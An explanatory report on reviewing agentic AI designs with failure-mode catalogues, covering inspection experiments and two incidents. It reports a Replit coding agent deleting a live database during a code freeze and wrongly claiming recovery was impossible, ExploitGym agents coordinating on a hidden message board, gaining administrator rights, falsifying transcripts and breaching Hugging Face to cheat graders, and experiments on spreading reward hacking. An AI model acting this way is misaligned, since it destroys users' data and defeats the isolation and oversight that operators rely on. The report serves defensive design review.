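A company that borrows tests from other people's red teaming should also prefer attacks that succeeded against the most resistant systems. Attacks that had fooled Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the selected attacks from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus.

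Engineers can also fix the exact example without fixing the underlying flaw, so each finding needs several test variants. If a finding fits no existing row in the worksheet, the team should add a row before writing the test, because the test records only one way the failure can happen.

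## Experiments on structured and unguided review

Working through a failure-mode catalogue is worth the time only if reviewers find more problems that way than by studying the design without one. The best experiments on this question concern requirements documents, ordinary software and hospital procedures. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published controlled experiment comparing reviewers of an agentic design who had a catalogue with reviewers who had none.

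### Checklists and procedures

In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 graduate students look for faults in two software specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam plant and one for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in one document and 26 in the other, all of them real mistakes rather than planted ones. The students worked in teams of three. Each student read alone for up to two hours, and then the team met to compile a joint list.

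The experiment compared three ways of reading:

- Ad hoc reviewers looked for every kind of fault in whatever way they liked.
- Checklist reviewers had the same task and a list of questions drawn from industrial checklists, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?"
- Procedure reviewers each followed a set of steps for finding one class of fault. One team member looked for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functions, and one for missing or ambiguous functions.

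Porter and Votta (1998) then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. The table gives the average share of known faults that teams reported, calculated from the published team results for both documents.

| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | 37% (13 inspections) | 25% (4 inspections) |
| Checklist | 33% (8 inspections) | 16% (4 inspections) |
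| Procedures | 51% (11 inspections) | 38% (4 inspections) |

The procedures clearly did best in both groups. Among the students, the small gap between ad hoc and checklist reading could easily be due to chance. Among the professionals, ad hoc reading did significantly better than the checklist, but each method was used in only four inspections.

This result is weaker evidence against catalogues than it looks, because the ad hoc reviewers had a list too. Every participant received a classification of faults with eight categories, such as missing functionality and inconsistent information. The experiment therefore shows that adding detailed questions to a list of categories didn't help, but not how people would have done with no list.

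The procedures' success is more surprising because they addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. On a University of Maryland page about the work, Porter adds that reviewers who used a procedure were better at finding the faults it targeted and no worse at finding others.

However, members of the procedure teams had specific steps to follow and also divided the work between them, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. A team that used procedures in its first inspection also had to use them in its second, so that the training wouldn't influence a later ad hoc or checklist inspection. As a result, Porter and Votta couldn't rule out that the teams that used only procedures happened to be more able.

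The team meetings produced no net gain. Among the professionals, teams found new faults amounting to 5.0% of the total in meetings, but left out 6.7% that a member had already found. Porter and Votta suggest that reviewers forgot some findings, or that colleagues talked them out of others.

### Turning an entry into a procedure

Most catalogue entries resemble Porter and Votta's checklist questions. Microsoft's entry on human-in-the-loop bypass describes how an approval step can fail, but leaves reviewers to decide where to look and when they have looked enough. A team could turn it into a procedure like this one:

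1. List every tool that can spend money, delete something or send data out.
2. For each tool, trace every path on the drawing that leads to it.
3. Mark each path on which no software checks for a person's agreement.
4. For each approval request, write down where its text comes from, and mark any text that the model writes.

On OpenAI's Operator, the third step would have flagged the path to the checkout unless software enforced the confirmation rule.

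Since nobody knows whether the steps or the division of labour made the difference, a team should copy both. One reviewer might trace approvals, another everything that can write to memory, and a third the messages between agents. Someone should also go through the rest of the catalogue, because a few procedures won't cover it all. Everyone should submit written findings before the meeting, and the team should keep each finding on the worksheet unless it records a reason for dropping it.

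Writing procedures is extra work, and Porter and Votta strongly suspected that each organisation would need its own. A company that builds many similar agents can reuse its procedures. For a single small agent, procedures for the two or three most damaging failures may be enough.

### How much of a list people use

STRIDE is Microsoft's older threat list for ordinary software. Its six categories are spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws the system's data flows, looks up which categories apply to each kind of element, and works through a tree of more specific threats for each one. This process resembles a catalogue review of an agent much more than reading a specification does.

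*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) measured how well 57 master's students applied the technique over three years of a university course. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system with no security features. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with login and access controls.

| Measure | First two years | Third year |
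|---|---|---|
| Valid threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats missed | 64% | 69% |

The hourly rate for the first two years leaves out the time teams spent writing up their threats. Including that time halves the rate to 0.9 per hour.

The share of threats missed is the most important figure for anyone using a catalogue. The researchers calculated it by counting the threat-tree entries that applied to the system but weren't in the team's report. The students therefore overlooked almost two-thirds of the relevant entries in a list they had been told to use. The count left out threats that weren't in the trees, so the true share was presumably higher.

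The researchers found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. They thought the students were overwhelmed by the number of entries, with 20 for denial of service alone. Checking everything in an average diagram of about 14 elements would have meant considering 214 threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

Results also varied widely between teams. One reported 53 of 55 applicable threats and another 8 of 60. Teams that spent more time didn't find more threats.

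The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether STRIDE beats unguided review. In the third year, though, the four teams wrote requirements for login and access before they used STRIDE, and all four neglected login even though the assignment explicitly asked for it. After using STRIDE, they required hard-to-guess passwords, protected transmission, sessions that time out and monitoring for suspicious attempts. STRIDE probably helped, but the teams were also looking at the problem for a second time.

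The obvious remedy in a catalogue review is to require a written answer for every entry, including those the team rules out. A skipped threat then leaves a visible blank row, whereas in a free-form report it is easy to miss. This requirement matters more as lists get longer.

### Changing the order of the work

Analysts usually apply STRIDE either to each element of the diagram in turn or to each interaction between elements. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) randomly assigned 45 students to one of these methods and had them analyse a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. The original 2018 experiment had 110 students in larger teams.

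| | By element, 2018 | By interaction, 2018 | By element, 2022 | By interaction, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Share correct | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

Analysis by element came out slightly ahead in 2018 and slightly behind in 2022. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Mbaka and Tuma couldn't show that the variants perform equally well either. Teams in the 2022 interaction group alone found anywhere from zero to almost 11 correct threats an hour, so a modest difference between the variants would have been very hard to detect. The 2018 experiment did find a significant difference in how many threats teams missed, but the replication didn't measure missed threats.

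The share of correct threats was about half that found by Scandariato and colleagues. This difference is probably weak evidence about STRIDE, because the pairs had about two hours, while the earlier teams spent an average of 25. Mbaka and Tuma also counted a threat as incorrect if it lacked a proper description or assumption, and a couple of teams submitted long lists without them.

Deciding which assets matter before looking for threats may make more difference. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, observed two teams, seven industry experts in all, analysing an app that updates the software in vehicles. One team used ordinary STRIDE and ranked its threats at the end. The other team used an extended version. It first marked the system's valuable assets on the diagram, rated how important each was to protect, and wrote down its assumptions. It then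 followed the important assets through the system and skipped threats that didn't affect them.

| Threats found | Ranking last | Ranking first |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Too vague to judge | 15 | 0 |

Both teams found about the same number of valid threats, but the first-ranked team found twice as many serious ones, including all four that the last-ranked team found. It also described threats better. The last-ranked team wrote "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." without discussing how, while the first-ranked team worked out how an attacker could collect the data and what they could do with it.

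Only one team used each method, so differences between the teams could explain all of these results. The ranking-first team had an extra member, although that person was a trainee, and a member of the ranking-last team arrived half an hour late on the last day. The ranking-last team also finished about an hour early, so it might have found more if it had kept going.

The approach is still worth trying on agents because it takes little effort. For the email assistant, the team would first agree that confidential mail must not reach outsiders, then trace that mail through the assistant's memory, its replies and the email tool. STPA starts from losses for much the same reason. A team may skip something it wrongly considers unimportant, so it should return to the skipped parts if time allows.

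### Two teams, two lists of failures

FMEA results also depend on who does the analysis. In 2009, two teams at hospitals in the same English health service trust each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises the other differences. The teams had ten causes in common, out of 21 on one list and 32 on the other, and nine recommendations in common, out of 26 and 39. They did not agree on the five most serious failures.

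The teams listed about 83 different failures between them (50 + 50 − 17), and a fifth of those appeared on both lists. The overlap was smaller than in the study of automatic car braking, where the two analysts used different methods.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Of the 50 failures on one list, the other team had found 17, or 34%. If the first list is a fair sample of all the failures there are, the other team found about 34% of the total. Its own 50 failures would then be 34% of the total, which gives:

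50 / 0.34 ≈ 147

That would leave about 64 failures on neither list. Such estimates are usually too low, because some failures are easier to spot and both teams tend to find them. But this one could be too high, since the teams worked at different hospitals and may have had slightly different procedures in mind. Two reviewers can easily repeat the calculation on an agent's design if they work separately before comparing notes.

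Shebl, Franklin and Barber, who ran the experiment, later compared the two teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years (*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, 2012). Thirteen incidents were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

These teams had a structured method but no catalogue, so they relied on their own experience to identify what could go wrong. A list of general conditions would probably have helped. The Department of Defense's 1980 list and STPA both cover missing actions, so either would have led a reviewer straight to the missed dose. Shebl and colleagues concluded that FMEA teams probably need sources of information beyond personal experience, which is some of the best evidence for using a catalogue.

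The teams' scores were less useful than their lists. Their probability scores had little relation to how often staff reported each failure, and the teams rated most failures as far more severe than the reported incidents were. Some of this gap may come from the incident records, because staff don't report everything and already know the outcome when they do. But the two teams also disagreed with each other, with priority numbers that added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other.

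Westgard quotes the same researchers' estimate that a healthcare FMEA takes about 96 hours of staff time, based on eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. The researchers consider scoring the weakest and most time-consuming part. A team reviewing an agent could reasonably spend less time on scoring and use some of the time saved to make a second, independent list of failures.

### Language models as reviewers

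A language model doesn't tire of a long list, so it might avoid the omissions that Scandariato and colleagues observed. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) used general-purpose models to produce FMEA worksheets from diagrams of car systems. Compared with answers checked by an expert, the models were 92% accurate at extracting signals and categorising components, and 70–90% accurate at scoring severity, occurrence and detection. Poorly drawn diagrams made the results much worse, and the models couldn't reliably propose new ways to detect failures.

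These percentages measure how well the models read a diagram and fill in scores, not how many failure modes the models missed, which is what a design team most needs to know. Matching an expert's scores is also a modest achievement if two groups of experts can disagree as much as the hospital teams did.

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reports an earlier test with a similar limitation, in which models from early 2025 sorted threats to 5G networks into STRIDE's categories with at most 72% accuracy. Newer models would probably do better, but sorting known threats is a different task from finding them.

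In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their tool, ThreMoLIA, on two applications whose developers had deliberately included a total of 70 security flaws. This let the researchers count the tool's findings against a known set. ThreMoLIA combines GPT-5 with several threat lists, including OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS. They compared it with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which generates threats from a diagram using STRIDE and a fixed library.

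ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The second application, a bank with an AI customer assistant, had ten flaws related to AI, all of which ThreMoLIA found and Microsoft's tool missed. A reviewer working only from an old list could easily miss such flaws too. The AI flaws explain only part of the gap, because ThreMoLIA also found 48 of the bank's other 53 flaws, compared with 35 for Microsoft's tool.

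The comparison favoured ThreMoLIA in several ways. Its best result for the bank combined two configurations and used extra project documents. With only the diagram, it found 46 of the bank's 63 flaws, still more than the 35 that Microsoft's tool found. The researchers were testing their own product, and they didn't count false alarms, so a tool could have scored well by listing a very large number of threats. They renamed the applications, but GPT-5 might still have recognised them from its training.

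More importantly for catalogues, Adamov and colleagues didn't run GPT-5 without the threat lists, so their experiment can't show whether the lists helped the model find flaws.

The bank results also test the method of estimating missed failures from overlap. The two ThreMoLIA configurations found 54 and 52 flaws, with 48 in common. The same calculation gives a total of 54 × 52 / 48, or about 59, but the true number was 63. The estimate was too low, as expected, because two runs of one model tend to miss the same things. A team that uses a model as its second reviewer should therefore expect more undiscovered failures than the calculation gives.

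### The nearest test on an agentic design

*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports, partly with language-model agents. One method uses STRIDE listings for AI components, another is organised around attacks on datasets, models and inputs, and the third is a software tool that draws on MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP knowledge base.

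The methods identified different threats and gave limited support for finding problems involving the software supply chain or people. Both gaps are serious for agents, which often rely on third-party plugins and human approval.

Nobody in this study reviewed the system without a method, so the study can't show that any of the lists it compares beats unguided review. The researchers also scored the methods by how well they covered the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications, so finding a threat outside that list would not have raised a method's score. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods, including on whether each one revealed threats they would otherwise have missed. They had already read a report of the results, so it is hard to know what they would have found on their own.

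Controlled tests are scarce for related methods too. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the literature and selected eight papers on threat modelling for AI systems. They classified six as relying on case studies, one on a proof of concept and one on a usability study.

### What carries over to agents

The findings about human attention probably also apply to reviews of agentic systems. Nothing about an agentic design makes reviewers less likely to skip entries in a long list, forget a finding in a meeting or write a threat too vaguely to act on. Independent reviewers will probably still produce different lists of threats, and the differences may be larger for agents, since a security engineer and an office manager will have very different ideas of how an email assistant could fail.

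The percentages shouldn't be applied to reviews of agent designs. The specifications in Porter and Votta's experiments contained faults that a careful reader could confirm on the page, but many agent failures depend on how a model behaves, so reviewers may be unable to tell from a diagram whether a suspected failure is real. For example, they can establish that an attacker's text reaches the assistant's memory, but they need to test the running system to learn how often the assistant obeys it.

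It is also unclear whether a checklist would do as badly against ad hoc review when the system under review is an agent. Porter and Votta's participants had a fault classification and training in the notation, and ordinary requirements faults are familiar. Someone reviewing an agent for the first time may never have heard of memory poisoning and couldn't be expected to think of it unaided. A catalogue might therefore help newcomers to agents much more than the 1990s checklist helped its users. Experienced red teamers might gain little, which is what the experts interviewed by Yskout and colleagues believed about themselves.

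A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give teams the same agentic design and the same time to review it, and randomly assign them to use no list, a catalogue, or procedures based on the catalogue. They would score each team's findings against failures that testers had found in the running system, because scoring against the catalogue would favour the teams that had it. They should also count false alarms.

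Such a test would need more teams than most of these studies had. Porter and Votta's student teams using the same method on the same document typically differed from their average by about ten percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 16 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points.

A company can collect weaker evidence during its normal reviews. Reviewers first list every failure they can think of. Half of them then go through the catalogue, while the other half review the design again without it for the same length of time. Without that second group, the company would credit the catalogue with failures that people noticed only because they looked again.

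## Two incidents set against the lists

Until someone runs that experiment, real incidents offer a weaker test of the catalogues. For each incident, one can take only the lists published before it and ask three questions:

1. Did any list name the failure?
2. Would facts about the design, known at the time, have led a reviewer to that row?
3. Would the row have led to a control that mattered?

All three are necessary. A row called "harmful actions" would name almost every incident and help nobody prevent one.

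Hindsight makes the answers look better than they should. Anyone who knows that an agent deleted a database will notice a row about deleting databases, but a reviewer working before the incident would have seen that row among dozens of others, most describing failures that never happened to that system. It helps to require that the path to the row start from something visible on a drawing, and that the control be one a team could have chosen without knowing how the failure would happen.

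Looking only at incidents also biases the evidence against the catalogues, because a failure that a review prevents leaves no incident to study. Two incidents can therefore show how reviewers might miss a listed failure mode, but not how often catalogues help prevent failures.

### The deletion at Replit

Replit sells a coding agent that builds and runs applications from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, had spent nine days building with it. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

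Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. The agent's instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters and, according to Fortune (2025), a direction not to proceed without a person's approval. But the freeze existed only as text for the model to read, and SaaStr says Replit's platform had no way to enforce one.

The command destroyed live data because the application used one database for both development and live use. SaaStr hadn't realised this, although the information was available. In an undated thread on Replit's user forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a user worried about overwriting live data learns that Replit doesn't directly support separate databases.

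The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. SaaStr got its data back.

Nobody has established why the agent deleted the data. Its later messages described a panic after database queries came back empty, but a language model's explanation of its behaviour can be plausible without being true.

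### Finding the right row

Three months earlier, Microsoft's catalogue had described a very similar scenario, in which an agent deletes database entries, under "prioritization leading to user safety issues". The scenario's effect matches the Replit incident better than its cause does, because nobody knows whether Replit's agent was putting its task first.

A reviewer could still have missed the row, because its connection to the incident is clear only in the scenario. Someone checking a coding tool has little reason to stop at a title about user safety, and a database engineer might leave the whole safety half of Microsoft's grid to colleagues. The titles "excessive agency" and "insufficient isolation" are more helpful. The drawing would have shown the facts relevant to both, since the agent could run destructive commands and the database it worked on held live data.

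The closest threat in OWASP's February 2025 list was misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7). The December version uses the Replit deletion as an example of supply chain compromise, although nobody had compromised a supplier. Classifying it that way because Replit supplied SaaStr with an arguably unsafe product would make almost any product defect a supply chain attack. OWASP's Top 10 for agents, also from December, puts the deletion under rogue agents.

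These labels matter because each leads a reviewer towards different controls.

| Row | Available before the deletion? | Control it suggests | Would the control have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | Yes | Rules that put existing data ahead of the task | Only if software enforced them |
| Excessive agency | Yes | Remove powers that the task doesn't need | Yes |
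| Insufficient isolation | Yes | Keep the agent's experiments away from live data | Yes |
| Supply chain compromise | No | Check outside components and fix their versions | No |
| Rogue agents | No | Watch for a misbehaving agent and isolate it | Probably not, as one command can be enough |

Replit chose isolation. Within 72 hours, its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and live use, with the agent limited to the development database by default. According to Replit's later documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy.

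A reviewer could have asked for this control in advance, without any theory about panic or empty queries. They only had to see that the diagram connected the agent to the live database and ask whether the agent needed to write there. The answer to the third question is therefore yes for excessive agency and insufficient isolation. For the prioritization row, it is yes only if the reviewer went on from the agent's priorities to its access.

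A team that starts with the agent's actions relies less on guessing the right catalogue title. With STPA, the team would take the command "change the live database" and ask when giving it would do harm. An obvious answer is during a code freeze. The team could then search the catalogues for causes and controls, reading the scenarios as well as the titles.

The result also depends on who does the review. Replit could separate the databases, but SaaStr could only ask whether they were separate and keep its real data elsewhere if they weren't. SaaStr could also have tested a way to restore the data without relying on the agent's advice. Microsoft's row on hallucinations might have led to that precaution, since an agent's false statement does the most damage when a person has no other source to check.

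Replit's other changes are less convincing. It gave the agent access to the company's internal documentation so that the agent could describe the recovery options correctly, but a user who relies on the agent's word can still be misled. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can only discuss and plan, but SaaStr doubts that this enforces a code freeze.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI uses a set of tests called ExploitGym to measure how well its models can hack. Each agent has to break into a target program using a specified flaw. In July 2026, agents taking these tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

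OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts.

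The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would help them fool the automated scorer. Within hours of setting up the board, they found a shortcut that produced the right answers. They didn't rely on it, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR believes OpenAI ran no such check, so the shortcut would have worked.

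METR's findings about the agents' reasoning are less certain than the broad events. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and was one of the two models involved in the attack.

Each agent worked in its own container, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access. The containers installed software through a package service inside OpenAI. OpenAI says that many containers shared one login to this service by design, and METR understands that the service was never built to hide one user's activity from another. A complete system diagram would have shown many supposedly isolated agents connected to the same package service.

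### What a "no" would have removed

The last of OWASP's six questions is whether a system relies on several interacting agents. A reviewer who trusted that thousands of agents taking separate tests were isolated from one another would have answered "no" and dropped the three threats specific to groups of agents.

The word "relies" makes the question too narrow, because the tests didn't rely on any interaction between agents even though the design made it possible. A safer question is whether one agent can write anything that another can read.

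If the reviewer also answered "no" to the questions about stored memory and about needing people, and "yes" to the one about authentication because of the shared login, ten of the 17 threats would remain. Six of those ten fit something the agents did.

| Remaining threat | What the agents did | What the row could lead a reviewer to check |
|---|---|---|
| T3 Privilege compromise | In June, they gained administrator rights over the package service | What the shared login allows |
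| T4 Resource overload | On 4 July, their activity put the service out of action | Limits on each agent's requests |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | They looked for forbidden ways to pass | What an agent does when its task has no solution |
| T8 Untraceability | Some falsified results in their transcripts | Whether agents can alter their own records |
| T9 Identity spoofing | They used other people's credentials, found exposed online | Whose identity each agent can use |
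| T17 Supply chain compromise | They planted an altered component in the service's storage, though OpenAI found no sign that anything ran it | Who can write to the package service |

The other four would have helped less. Tool misuse and unexpected code execution are hard to apply when hacking is the assigned task. Goal manipulation assumes an attacker, and protocol abuse concerns official links between agents, which this design didn't have.

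The accounts differ on T8. METR found falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, and all of them were apparently small tests of the technique. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different logs, but a reviewer should leave T8 open until someone explains the discrepancy.

No row in the table describes independent agents organising themselves. Several rows would lead a reviewer to the package service, and Microsoft's insufficient isolation row would do so more directly because it covers effects on systems outside an agent's job. The answer to the first question is therefore only a partial yes. On the second question, the drawing contained the necessary facts, but the reviewer would have had to check whether "isolated" was accurate.

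Keeping the three multi-agent threats might not have added much. OWASP's controls for them include authenticating and encrypting messages, which only protects channels the designers know about.

### Two paths to close

The design needed one control on communication between agents and another on internet access. To control communication, the service could have given each agent a read-only view that hid anything other agents had left. A reviewer could have seen the need for this without knowing of any secret flaw, because, according to OpenAI, the agents used the shared login to build their first message board in May and exploited no vulnerability.

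Internet access was harder to foresee in detail because the agents got out through vulnerabilities in the package service that were previously unknown, so no catalogue could have listed them. But the service could fetch material from outside, so a reviewer could have asked what an agent could reach by taking control of it. OpenAI has removed the package service from this research environment, and its new security design assumes that any single service may be compromised.

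Closing the message board might not have stopped the break-in. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. The 198 test tasks (22% of the 898) that none of its models had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

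METR thinks the agents achieved things together that an agent of similar ability couldn't have achieved alone, even if it ran for a very long time. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. After another important discovery, hundreds of agents switched to the attack. Communication probably made the incident much larger, even if it didn't start the cheating.

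### What OpenAI knew before the restart

The fairest date for the test is 7 July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations. By then there was much more evidence than just the original drawing.

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
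- **4 July:** The service failed under the agents' activity.
- **5–6 July:** OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control. It rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new work and restricted the requests agents could make.

The day after the restart, agents found another way to leave messages. METR says they needed only the minimal permissions for installing software.

By 7 July, OpenAI's own responders had already identified the message board, so a reviewer with access to the incident records could no longer have defended a "no" to OWASP's sixth question. A worksheet like the one for the email assistant would list "the agents are isolated" as an assumption with an owner, to be reopened after an incident.

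That might still have failed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know at the time that the board existed or how significant the communication was. A rule for reopening a review works only if the person who owns the row hears about the incident.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could, in hindsight, have led to a faster response. Its claims about newer safeguards also need caution because of hindsight. For example, it says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company expanded this monitoring after learning what the agents had done. METR's investigation didn't cover how well any safeguards worked.

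### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Many of the agents at OpenAI had no honest way to pass. Vaid (2026) put agents in a similar position under controlled conditions, as reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. In most conditions, code that had passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, was labelled "accepted".

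Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and analysis in advance. About 80% of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% in the first round of working in teams, while the record was still empty.

Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence.

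Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Further experiments varied what agents learned about a cheat. The results come from three separate experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
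| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but many agents copied the cheats anyway because the rejected code stayed in the record. A team that scored the reviewer only on how many cheats it caught would overrate it.

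Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence than the label experiments, because an agent's exposure depended on how cheating had already spread.

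The cheating didn't always carry over to new problems. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were closer, at 39% and 32%.

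The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a team shouldn't assume that one company's models are always safer.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes cheating spreading similarly among research agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a weakness in the automatic checker. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

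None of the 34 failure modes in Microsoft's expanded catalogue describes this kind of spread. A reviewer would have to combine OWASP's T7, which covers the cheating, with the cascading failures entry in OWASP's Top 10, which covers spread.

MAST doesn't list the spread either, but its row on incorrect verification may be the most useful because it prompts a reviewer to ask which wrong results a check would accept. Asking this could expose the faulty test before any agent cheats. It also points to the control Vaid recommends, labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

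Teams whose agents share their work should still add a row for how bad examples spread. It should record which agents can see graded work and what happens to a bad example after someone finds it. Removing rejected cheats from the record seems sensible, but Vaid hasn't yet tested whether that stops agents from copying them.
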